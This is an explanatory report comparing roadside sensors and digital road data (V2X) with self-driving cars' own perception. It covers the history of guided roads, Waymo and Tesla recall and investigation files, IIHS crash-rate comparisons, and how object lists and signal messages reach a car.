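# Roadside sensors and digital road data for self-driving cars: benefits, costs and risks compared with onboard perception

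## What can a self-driving car learn from the road instead of its own sensors?

A self-driving car normally detects its surroundings with its own sensors. Road operators, or equipment beside the road, can also send passing cars facts and measurements, known as roadside data. Engineers class this under V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"), the exchange of data between a car and other cars, pedestrians' devices, networks or roadside units. A roadside unit is a fixed radio at a junction or on a gantry, often with its own computer and sensors. The idea predates the modern self-driving car, and early versions relied more on the road's equipment than on the car's.

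When a driverless car approaches a junction at 50 km/h, a lorry may hide half of the traffic signal, and a van parked just short of the crossing may hide a pedestrian. The car then has to infer from partial views what colour the signal is, whether the signal governs its lane, and whether anyone is about to step out from behind the van. Equipment at the junction could supply much of this information. The signal controller, the computer that switches the lamps, holds the colour as a setting. A roadside sensor (a camera, radar or lidar on a pole, signal or gantry) may have a clear view of the pedestrian. The road operator could go further and instruct the car to slow down.

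### The driving chain and the levels of automation

Automated driving is usually described as a chain of five steps. Sensing collects raw measurements. Perception turns them into a list of objects and their positions, such as a lorry, a lane edge or a red lamp. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path and a speed, and control works the steering, motor and brakes. Some systems train one neural network to do several of these steps at once, but every step still has to be done. An error in one step affects the later ones, so if perception misses a pedestrian, prediction won't estimate her path and planning won't allow room for her.

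Onboard perception, the car's own sensors and the software that interprets them, uses up to three main instruments. A camera records colour and fine detail but does not measure distance directly. Radar measures distance and closing speed from radio echoes, in darkness and in most weather, but shows objects only in coarse outline. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a precise three-dimensional set of points, but does not show the colour of traffic signals. Carreras, Daura and colleagues (2018), in *Road infrastructure support levels for automated driving*, started from the fact that the range and capability of these sensors limit what a car can perceive. Range and capability improve with money and time, but occlusion, the blocking of a sensor's view by a vehicle, building or other object, is mostly a matter of geometry, and a better camera behind a lorry still cannot see past it.

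How much a missed detection matters depends on who is there to catch it. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, sets out the usual scale, from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives or supervises. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions and also handles the fallback, meaning what the car does when something it relies on is lost, such as slowing down or pulling over, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over. The standard example is a driverless taxi that works in one part of a city. At Level 5, the system does all of this without being limited to set conditions.

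Level 4 matters most here because the conditions under which a Level 4 car drives itself can include the presence of particular road features, as well as the area, the weather and the type of road. A manufacturer could therefore make a working roadside unit one of the conditions, and the car would still be Level 4. But if the unit then failed, the car would have to bring itself to a safe stop without it. SAE International accepts stopping in the lane, which takes little perception but is dangerous on a fast road.

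### Declared data, observed data and commands

Roadside input comes in three kinds. Declared data is information the road operator sets or knows, such as a signal's colour or a lane closure. Observed data is information inferred from roadside sensors, such as a cyclist's position. Commands direct the car to do something.

A car that relies on its cameras to read a traffic signal has to find the lamps, sometimes past the edge of a lorry, and judge which one is lit. If the signal's controller broadcasts the colour it has set, the car no longer has to infer it from images. The car still has to match the message to its own lane, check that the message is recent, and assume that the lamps show what the controller ordered. The controller can also broadcast when the colour is due to change, which cameras cannot measure. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative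 Driving Automation* (2025) lists a signal's current phase as shared "state" and its timing as shared "intent". The timing is less certain than the current phase, since many signals lengthen or shorten a green as traffic arrives.

Errors in declared data tend to be clerical, as when a crew packs up its cones and nobody deletes the lane closure. Even when the data correctly shows a green light, the junction may not be clear, because another driver may be running the red.

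The pedestrian's position, by contrast, has to be observed, because nobody set it. A camera on the signal pole may have a clear line to her, and radio can carry the result past the van. The US road-safety regulator noted in the Federal Register (2023) that car-to-car messages arrive around corners and through poor weather and light, where a car's own sensors can struggle. But roadside software still has to pick her out of the image, classify her as a person and place her on a map. It can miss her, misplace her or report someone who is not there, as the car's software can. Observed data therefore moves the inference to another sensor, which has a better view but adds a delay. If that delay is a fifth of a second, a car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres in the meantime.

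FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, describes almost the same scene. Roadside equipment at a crossing reports an approaching pedestrian. An automated car may use the report along with its own sensors to plan its approach, but the car's planner still makes the decision.

Whoever sends a car a command takes over part of the driver's job, because a command enters the chain at planning, whereas declared and observed data enter at perception. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) describes the receiver's role as "I will do as directed." SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024), for example, sets out a concept and test procedure in which roadside infrastructure prescribes how automated cars merge. A single message can contain both data and a command. AustriaTech, an Austrian transport agency, gives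 the example of a road message telling cars to use lane 2 because there are roadworks on lane 1 in 500 metres. The roadworks are declared data, while "use lane 2" is a command. A car that received only the roadworks data could choose when to change lanes. A red-light message is data even though the law obliges the car to stop, because the message carries only the colour and the car decides where and how hard to brake.

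European road operators have a scale for this support, the Infrastructure Support Levels for Automated Driving, which runs from E, a conventional road, up to A. As Harrer (2019) described it for a European workshop, a Level C road provides dynamic digital information, a Level B road detects traffic in detail and sends that information to automated cars in real time, and a Level A road guides the cars, singly or in groups, to improve the overall flow. These three levels correspond roughly to declared data, observed data and commands. A higher level means the road does more, but not necessarily that a car gains more. For the half-hidden signal, for example, the most dependable help is the declared message at Level C.

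### Extra, redundant or necessary

The same message can be a convenience for one car but necessary for another to drive safely. You can tell which by looking at what the car does when the data stops.

Road data is extra information if the car drives just as safely without it. Signal timing is the clearest example. It lets a car slow down early for a light about to turn red, and without it the car brakes a little later. SAE International puts cooperation in this category and says nothing in its document should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

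A redundant second source is one that can do the same job as the first when the first fails. Signal colour could work this way, once by camera and once by radio. It only works if the two fail for different reasons, and the designer also has to decide what happens when the camera reads red and the message reads green. (Treating the signal as red is the obvious answer, at the price of some needless stops.)

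Some self-driving vehicles cannot drive without information from the road. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes a fleet of trucks at Westrack, a pavement-testing track in Nevada, that steered by sensing a signal in a buried cable. Together they logged more than 800,000 km. The designers installed two of nearly everything, including the cable. But where the crew had laid the cable slightly off line, the trucks followed the error, swaying at the same spot on every lap until they wore grooves in the asphalt and the section needed repaving. Elsewhere, the flexing pavement moved the cable along its conduit until it snapped. SAE International's definitions would class such a vehicle as "cooperative rather than autonomous" because it depends on outside entities for important functions.

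A car can move from the first of these conditions to the last without anyone deciding that it should, because the move requires only a different rule in the planner, not different equipment or messages. In the van example, a car that needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 23 metres from 50 km/h and about 10 metres from 30 km/h. A cautious car with no view behind the van slows down every time, in case someone is there. If it slows further when a roadside camera reports a pedestrian, the report is extra information, and losing it leaves the car no worse off than it was without the camera. If the car instead keeps to 50 km/h because the camera reports nobody, its safety depends on the camera not having missed anyone. The camera is not a redundant source in this case either, because the car cannot see behind the van to check it.

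### From guided roads to self-contained cars

For the first few decades, nearly everyone who planned automated driving assumed the third kind of reliance. General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair showed the motorways of 1960, where cars would keep safe distances by "automatic radio control" (Ferlis, 2007, *The Dream of an Automated Highway*). Its designer, Norman Bel Geddes, modelled the system on railways, where track circuits can stop a train that follows another too closely. In *Magic Motorways*, Geddes (1940) argued that automatic safety depended on both car and road, and that the devices would have to be obligatory for all cars because they "would do no good just here and there". The need for such wide adoption has been a problem for the idea ever since.

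In the 1950s General Motors and the electronics company RCA built prototype cars that followed a steel cable in the road while control towers managed the overall flow of traffic, according to the Computer History Museum's *Where to?*. Late in the decade Nebraska's roads department put RCA's guidance circuits into 400 feet of public highway outside Lincoln. VeloceToday dates this test to 1958. The technology worked, but its cost was a problem. An explainer on the history site Bunk gives estimates of up to $200,000 per lane-mile, enough to add more than 40 per cent to the cost of the Interstate system.

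Congress revived the idea in 1991 and asked for a working prototype by 1997. The resulting demonstrations ran from 7 to 10 August 1997 on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 near San Diego, according to the organisers' announcement in The Auto Channel's *NAHSC* (1997). In one, a team from the University of California, Berkeley, ran eight Buicks in a platoon 6.5 metres apart, steering by magnets in the lane. By burying the magnets north or south pole up, engineers could also write a binary code that warned of curves ahead, a durable form of declared data. Carnegie Mellon University's "free agents" used cameras, radar and laser sensors instead of magnets. When one of them detected a plastic barrel in its lane, it radioed the position to the vehicles behind, and they changed lanes before their own sensors had detected it. The same cars also sped up in response to a simulated order from a traffic centre.

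Thorpe and colleagues, who built the free agents and were not neutral, thought magnets and barriers might suit a few congested urban motorways. But only about 100,000 of the 4 million miles of road in the United States had limited access, so they thought cars would need their own sensors to be safe everywhere else. The government ended the programme after the demonstration, and its successor, due to start in 1998, put more weight on vehicle-centred technology and driver warnings. Looking back for the Federal Highway Administration, Ferlis thought cost and deployment were perhaps the greatest obstacle, because special lanes would stand half empty until enough people bought equipped cars.

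The races that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007 led developers to focus on onboard sensors for a long time. Competitors got satellite positioning and a file describing the route, but their vehicles had to sense everything else themselves. None finished the desert course in 2004. Five did in 2005, and in 2007 six completed a mock city course among moving traffic. Google hired leading members of the winning teams and began its own programme in 2009. A car that needed no roadside equipment or data could drive wherever its software was good enough, and developers could introduce such cars one at a time without first getting a highway department to agree.

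Radio kept its advocates because it could warn cars of hazards hidden from their own sensors, a problem the races had not addressed. Boran, Bostrom and colleagues (2012), in *Saving Lives with V2X versus On-Board Sensing Systems*, held that communication could in theory prevent nearly all accidents, including those involving such hazards, but that many cars and roads would lack it for years. On 12 January 2017 the US road-safety regulator proposed requiring all new light vehicles to broadcast their speed, heading and braking to one another. The proposal covered car-to-car rather than roadside data, but it would have put V2X radios into every new car. Most organisations that commented supported it, while most individual citizens who commented raised concerns such as hacking and privacy. In 2020 the communications regulator gave 45 of the band's 75 megahertz to other uses and required most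 of the remainder to switch to a different radio technology. When the road-safety regulator withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023, it wrote in the Federal Register that V2X held "tremendous promise" and that the agency would need significant further analysis before deciding whether any standard was appropriate.

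## Where does onboard perception fall short, and does it still need help?

The argument for roadside data has five premises:

1. Some facts that a car needs are hidden from its sensors or ambiguous to them.
2. The road can supply those facts more reliably than the car can infer them.
3. Supplying them costs less than building better cars.
4. Cars can depend on the supply.
5. Somebody can hold the owner of the equipment and its data in check.

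A car whose safety depends on the road needs all five conditions to be met. A city that only wants to offer extra information can relax the fourth. The first always applies, because roadside sensors and data aren't worth buying if cars already detect everything they need.

Companies that sell roadside equipment tend to argue from the first three. Kendrick wrote *Why V2X will make the difference for Autonomous Vehicle success* as president of one such company, Kapsch TrafficCom North America, and so has a commercial interest in the argument. Kendrick correctly points out that a camera cannot see around corners and that lidar cannot detect a cyclist behind the next truck. The economic argument is weaker. Kendrick suggests that a roadside sensor could save each car from needing "ultra-expensive LiDAR to see around corners", but no lidar can see around corners, and lidar prices have been falling.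 The essay does not discuss what happens when the equipment fails or who controls it.

### What the recall and investigation files record

A self-driving car can drive badly because it lacks information or because it makes a poor decision with the information it has. Roadside data mainly helps with the first problem. Files from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, often give enough detail to tell the two apart. In a recall report, the manufacturer describes its own defect, and in an opening notice, the regulator describes what it plans to investigate. Neither is an independent finding of cause. The driverless cases below all involve Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car programme.

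On 23 January 2026, a child in Santa Monica, California, ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and was hit by a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard. Waymo said the child's injuries were minor. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) places the collision within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. This was a case of occlusion, since the SUV hid the child from the car's sensors. A camera across the street might have had a clear view of the child, but it could have helped only if one had been installed on that block and its warning had reached the car in the second or two available. NHTSA is also asking whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby, which were reasons to expect a child even before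 one was visible.

Onboard sensors are sometimes enough when a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) describes a video in which a Waymo stops in time. Waymo chose which clips to release, so the video shows that such a stop is possible but is little evidence of how often the cars manage it.

Roadside sensors and digital road data could have helped most at temporary roadworks. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway, and on 19 April five more did much the same. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*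 (2026), which Waymo filed for 3,871 vehicles, attributes the incidents to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving priority to avoiding another hazard, or both.

Declared data would have dealt with the first cause. The Phoenix closures were scheduled in advance, and a message giving the ramp and the hours would have let the cars take another route. It would have helped less with the second cause, because a car that drives between cones to avoid something else might also disregard a closure message. Waymo's remedy addresses both causes. New software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Separately, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better. The report does not give the source of that information, but a road agency's list of closures is the obvious candidate. Such a list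 can reach the fleet over the internet, without roadside radio.

With school buses, the problem was how the cars responded to information they already had. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus, then drove on while the signals were still active. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo had already programmed its cars not to hold up buses. After the release, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move it out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

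A radio message that the stop arm was out would not have prevented this, because the car had already stopped for it. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but the problem continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the work was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

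In one of those later incidents, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils in clear daylight. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reports that six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo.

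The bus could have prevented this mistake by broadcasting the state of its lights and stop arm, so that neither the software nor the worker had to judge them from images. Such a broadcast would be declared data, but it would come from the bus and need no equipment on the street. A traffic-signal controller could likewise broadcast the state of its lights at a junction, as long as it has power. Many signals lost power in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

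Outside data can help a car deal with flooding, but the car must also respond properly to what it detects. On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect similarly, saying that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop. A camera or lidar can detect standing water but cannot easily measure its depth, so a roadside gauge or a closure message could have shown whether the lane was passable. Still, the car had reason enough to stop once it detected that the lane might be impassable. Waymo's interim remedy, applied to all 3,791 affected vehicles that day, used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The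 cars therefore now rely on outside information for flooding too, again without roadside equipment.

Glare and fog can also degrade a car's view without the car detecting it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, which means it steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road. It relies on cameras, and its software should detect when poor visibility has degraded their images and warn the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an evaluation of failures in that check. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall, covering about 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, 2026). The file lists nine crashes, one fatal. Tesla's update might have prevented only three of the nine, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

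A fog warning from the road operator would reach a car that relies on cameras even when those cameras can't see well, but a roadside camera in the same fog would see little better than the car's own. Radar works much better than cameras in fog, whether it is mounted on a pole or on the car, so the Tesla crashes support adding a second kind of onboard sensor at least as strongly as they support help from the road. The crashes are also weak evidence about driverless cars, because Waymo's vehicles carry radar and lidar as well as cameras.

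### How safe driverless cars already are

Onboard perception therefore still needs help, but only with a fairly short list of facts: people and vehicles behind an obstruction, the state of some signals, the depth of floodwater, and scheduled closures. How much those facts matter depends on how often driverless cars crash without them, which cannot be determined from recall files.

The best outside measurement comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which motor insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. It covered about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, and about 222 billion human miles (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). For crashes of the kind people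 usually report to the police, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The reduction varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40 per cent less often. The reduction also varied by city, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

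These percentages rest on only 64 Waymo crashes, and the researchers had to decide which incidents to count. The federal reporting order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The researchers also had to clean the crash records. They removed hundreds of redundant records, then discarded about a quarter of the rest because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes, which covered all companies, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 per cent of them to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, for instance, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

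A different reader might have drawn that line elsewhere and got a somewhat different figure. The data are also biased against Waymo, because human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, while companies risk trouble with the regulator if they omit any. In an April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location, one up-to-date record for each crash, and an end to the redaction of entire crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable as fleets grow, and limit their results to the cars they studied. The human group also includes drunk, drowsy or distracted drivers, so a car can beat the average without matching a sober and attentive driver.

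Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and adds Atlanta to the four cities. Counting crashes regardless of fault, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95 per cent reduction works out at about three crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

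The 82 per cent is very close to the 81 per cent that IIHS found. This is reassuring, but the two figures are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's crash reports and mileage. The results for individual cities differ more. The gap is widest in Austin, where Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, while IIHS, with a small sample, found slightly more reportable crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes. The results differ partly because the two counted different kinds of crashes. In San Francisco, the human benchmark probably matters too. Waymo adjusts its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and the resulting human injury rate for San Francisco is more than three times the rate for Phoenix. Its own cars' rates in the two cities are nearly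 the same.

### What is left for the road to prevent

The company's breakdown by crash type allows a rough estimate of how many injuries roadside data could still prevent. The human column gives the number of injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
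| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary, following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| All others | 20 | 3 |

The case for roadside sensors is strongest for crashes at intersections and crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Human drivers would have had about 562 of these crashes, while Waymo's cars had 31, or roughly one every nine million miles. Perfect roadside data could have prevented at most those 31, and the real number must be lower because some will have involved nothing hidden. For example, a driver can hit the side of a Waymo that is in plain view. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, which at the same rate would mean about one such crash every two weeks.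 In a comment that Waymo published with those figures, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute called the intersection results particularly positive because intersections remain a significant safety challenge.

Roadside data therefore has to be judged by how much it would improve the safety record of cars that already drive themselves. Suppose a trial with human drivers shows that sensors at junctions would halve the number of injured pedestrians. Halving the 93 expected crashes in the table would prevent about 46, but halving the number for Waymo's cars would prevent only three or four. The percentage might also be different for Waymo's cars. It could be lower if their remaining crashes are the hardest to prevent, or higher if those are the crashes where something was hidden, because a roadside sensor would help most there.

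The table may understate the need. Waymo's cars carry an expensive set of sensors, and its figures come from five cities with little snow. A cheaper car in a harsher climate might benefit more from roadside help. The table also leaves out dangerous driving that hurt nobody, including every school-bus incident in the 2025 recall. The largest remaining group, the 88 front-to-rear crashes, probably consists mostly of other drivers running into a Waymo, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were seldom the striking vehicle. Better information for the Waymo would not prevent many of these crashes. A warning to the driver behind might prevent more, and Kendrick is right that roadside messages can reach human drivers too. But that benefit would come from improving human driving, and a city could pursue it even if no car drove itself.

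### Slowing down where the car cannot see

Better perception probably explains only part of Waymo's safety record. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2020, estimated that automated cars would avoid about a third of police-reported crashes simply by perceiving more accurately than people and never becoming incapacitated. To avoid the rest, developers would have to program the cars to put safety first. Waymo's reductions of 68 to 82 per cent are more than twice that estimate. If the estimate was roughly right, much of the gain has come from how the cars are programmed to drive.

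Developers who want to rely on the vehicle alone argue that a car must be able to drive on roads as they are, because most will never have special equipment. Carnegie Mellon's "free agents" team made that argument in 1997, and the remedies in Waymo's three recall reports are consistent with it. Each remedy changes the car's software, its maps or the conditions in which it may drive, and none requires roadside equipment.

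One answer to occlusion is that a car can slow down where it cannot see, since dropping from 50 to 30 km/h more than halves the stopping distance. Waymo's construction-zone software does this when it slows for suspected roadworks. NHTSA applies a similar standard in its Santa Monica investigation by examining how cautiously the car drove past the obstructions. This answer is strong because slowing down needs no new equipment and works on every street.

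However, a car can slow down for a poor view only if it recognises that its view is poor, and Tesla's system is under investigation over that step. Slowing down also does little against a fast-moving hazard, such as a driver who runs a red light from behind a building. Caution causes delays too, since a car that slowed for every van on a street lined with parked vans would crawl the whole way. Kendrick cites a simulation in which over-cautious automated cars without connectivity slowed traffic by 20 per cent, while connected ones raised the capacity of signalised junctions by up to 80 per cent. A supplier picked that study, and it measured traffic flow rather than safety, but the trade-off between caution and delay is real. So far, other drivers have run into the back of Waymo's cars less often than into human-driven ones, despite fears that cautious cars would be hit more.

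Some prominent advocates of cooperative driving accept that the car's own abilities come first. One is Chen Shanzhi, chief technology officer of China Information and Communication Technology Group, a state-owned telecoms equipment maker with its own interest in the outcome. In an interview with Li (2024), in *Smart cars, roads and online cloud integration urged to improve safety*, he called standalone intelligence the basis of the whole system and said, "If vehicles lack intelligence, there's no need for interaction." In his view, roads and networks make up for the limits of standalone intelligence, such as sensor range and the growing demand for computing power. Carmakers are also interested. In October 2026, Nissan, Subaru and Toyota showed systems that combine onboard equipment with cloud data and communications (Chiang, 2026, *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance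 autonomous driving*).

Chen and the vehicle-only developers therefore agree that a car needs good sensors and software of its own, but they disagree about whether the remaining hazards justify a public network. The answer may vary by location. On a quiet street with one parked van, slowing down delays the car by a few seconds and needs nobody's permission. A roadside sensor is more useful at a busy junction with blind approaches, where the danger may be another vehicle at full speed. Wuhan has begun with what Chen calls a "thin network" at key intersections and on highways. It is one of 20 Chinese cities piloting vehicle-road-cloud integration, the national programme that links cars with roadside equipment and city computing platforms.

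## How does roadside data reach a car and enter its decisions?

Suppose a city mounts a lidar on a signal pole at one such intersection. A cyclist is riding at 18 km/h along the far side of a stopped lorry. The lorry hides her from a driverless car approaching at 50 km/h, but the lidar has a clear view of her. Before the car can use the lidar's measurements, software has to turn them into a message, a radio has to deliver it, and the car has to fit it into its own picture of the road. An error at any step can spoil the report, so whether the road can supply facts more reliably than the car can infer them depends on all these steps as well as on the sensor's view.

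### From the lidar to the map

A lidar registers a cyclist as a small cluster of points. *CoInfra* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of 14 sensor nodes on light poles at the University of Waterloo in Canada, each about 7.5 metres up, with a lidar, two cameras and a small computer. A single node's lidar put an average of 23 points on a bicycle and 11 on a pedestrian, compared with 118 on a car. With so few points, software can easily miss a distant cyclist. The height helps the lidar see over cars, but a lorry can still hide a cyclist from one pole, so it helps to put several around a junction. In freezing rain, ice also blocked some of the beams.

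Software groups the points, classifies the group as a cyclist and links it to detections from earlier sweeps. This linking, called tracking, gives the cyclist's speed and direction and helps remove false detections that appear once and vanish. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1:15-scale model junction whose roadside software discarded any detection more than 13.5 cm (about two metres at full size) from the last known position of a human-driven car. A strict version of that rule would also discard a real road user who had just come into view.

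So far the cyclist's position is relative to the lidar. To convert it to map coordinates, the software needs the lidar's position and angle. Ning and colleagues found these first with printed markers that a precisely located shuttle bus had measured, then by matching each lidar's points to a detailed three-dimensional map. They repeat the calibration when a mount may have shifted. If a knock turns the lidar by half a degree, the software reports everyone in the wrong place, and the error grows with distance.

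Each measurement also needs a time stamp from a clock that agrees with the car's. The Waterloo nodes start their sweeps together every tenth of a second, and most stay within 5 milliseconds of the target time. When the sensors ran independently, they strayed by up to about 40 milliseconds.

A server that merges reports from several nodes needs a limit on how long it waits for the slowest. When Ning and colleagues replayed recorded network delays from eight nodes, waiting for every report took 44 ms on average, but one time in a hundred it took more than 75 ms. They then set a deadline based on each node's recent delays and replaced any late report with a prediction from that node's last one. This cut the one-in-a-hundred figure to 57 ms without losing any objects. Processing on the pole takes another 52 ms on average, so the cyclist's position is about 95 ms old when the server sends it to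 the car.

### What the messages contain

Four kinds of message carry most of the data described so far. The signal phase and timing message (SPaT) gives the current colour for each group of lamps that change together, and the earliest and latest times it could change. SPaT doesn't include lane positions, so the car also needs the junction map message (MAP), which gives the shape of each lane, the turns it allows and the group of lamps that controls it.

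To find out whether its traffic light is red, the car works out which lane it is in, looks up that lane's signal group in the map message and reads the group's colour. If its position estimate is off by one lane, it may read the green arrow for the turning lane next to it. The same can happen if a crew repaints the lanes and nobody updates the map message.

A work-zone notice gives a place, a cause and a period of validity, after which the car should discard it. In Europe, the notice is sent as a DENM, a type of message for events such as roadworks or a recent accident (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*).

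The cyclist appears in a shared object list, which European standards call a collective perception message. Her entry gives an identifier, a type and a position, and can also include her speed, the age of the measurement and the software's confidence in it. She doesn't need to carry a device. Todisco and colleagues consider this a main advantage over older messages, in which road users report only themselves, because most pedestrians and cyclists will probably never carry a transmitter.

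Such a list is small. Todisco and colleagues count 13 bytes for the basic facts about each object, plus about 50 bytes of headers. To let cars check who sent the message, the sender adds a 231-byte certificate once a second and an 89-byte digest to the messages in between. With the digest, a message that reports only the cyclist is about 150 bytes, more than half of it security data. A fuller entry might take 50 bytes, so sending a list of 50 objects ten times a second would take 50 × 50 × 10 = 25,000 bytes a second, or 0.2 megabits per second (Mbit/s).

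An object list that omits the cyclist is harder to interpret, because the road behind the lorry may be empty or the lorry may be hiding her from the pole's sensors too. The European format can distinguish these cases. A sender can describe each sensor's normal coverage and, in a separate field, the regions where its actual view differs. *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception*, a 2025 review of these standards, lists that field as optional. A car that receives a list without it should not treat a missing cyclist as evidence of a clear road.

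### Direct radio or the mobile network

Direct short-range radio carries the message from the roadside unit to every equipped car within a few hundred metres, without a phone mast or a subscription. Two incompatible kinds of equipment do this. One is a variant of Wi-Fi, known as ITS-G5 in Europe and DSRC in the United States, in which each radio checks that the channel is free before transmitting. The other, C-V2X, grew out of mobile-phone standards but has a direct mode that works outside network coverage. In that mode, radios can reserve time slots at regular intervals, which suits messages of constant size. An object list grows as more people reach the junction, and if it no longer fits its slot, the radio has to find a new one.

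The choice of radio differs by region. More than two million cars sold in Europe have ITS-G5, according to Todisco and colleagues, while China and the United States are settling on C-V2X but have not yet settled on which generation to use. The FCC, the US communications regulator, requires the remaining DSRC roadside units to stop transmitting on 14 December 2026.

Data sent over the mobile network takes a longer route, through a mast and usually a server, but it can reach any equipped car with coverage, and one server can combine data from many poles. In Waterloo, object lists of 1 to 2 kilobytes (KB) took an average of 24 ms to get from the pole to the server over commercial 5G, and none were lost. Longer tests with slightly larger messages averaged 28 to 32 ms, and weather made little difference. Fewer than one message in 200 took more than 100 ms. These results come from one campus, and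 Rogers, the network operator, supported the work and employed one of its authors. The results also exclude the time data takes to get from the server to the car.

Direct radio is not clearly faster than the mobile network. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Necessity of Adaptive Data Fusion in Infrastructure-Augmented Autonomous Driving System*, measured delays of 15 to 35 ms between roadside units and cars over an early form of C-V2X, with occasional peaks of 100 ms and some lost messages. The average delays of the two links are so close that the rare long delays and losses matter more when choosing between them. The choice also depends on how the data will be used. A closure notice is still useful a minute late, so the mobile network suits it well. The cyclist's position loses much of its value within a second, and a direct link avoids sending it through a server.

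### What the car does with the message

When the message arrives, the car checks the message's signature and age, and whether the location is relevant to the car's route. It then estimates the cyclist's current position from the reported one, converts it from map coordinates to a position relative to the car, and looks for a match among the objects its own sensors are tracking.

If the report is a metre or two off, matching can fail in two ways. The software may list one cyclist twice and brake for someone who isn't there. It may also match the hidden cyclist to a visible one riding nearby, and so miss the hidden one. If the car's own sensors have a clear view of the reported spot and it is empty, the report is probably misplaced, but they cannot check a spot behind the lorry.

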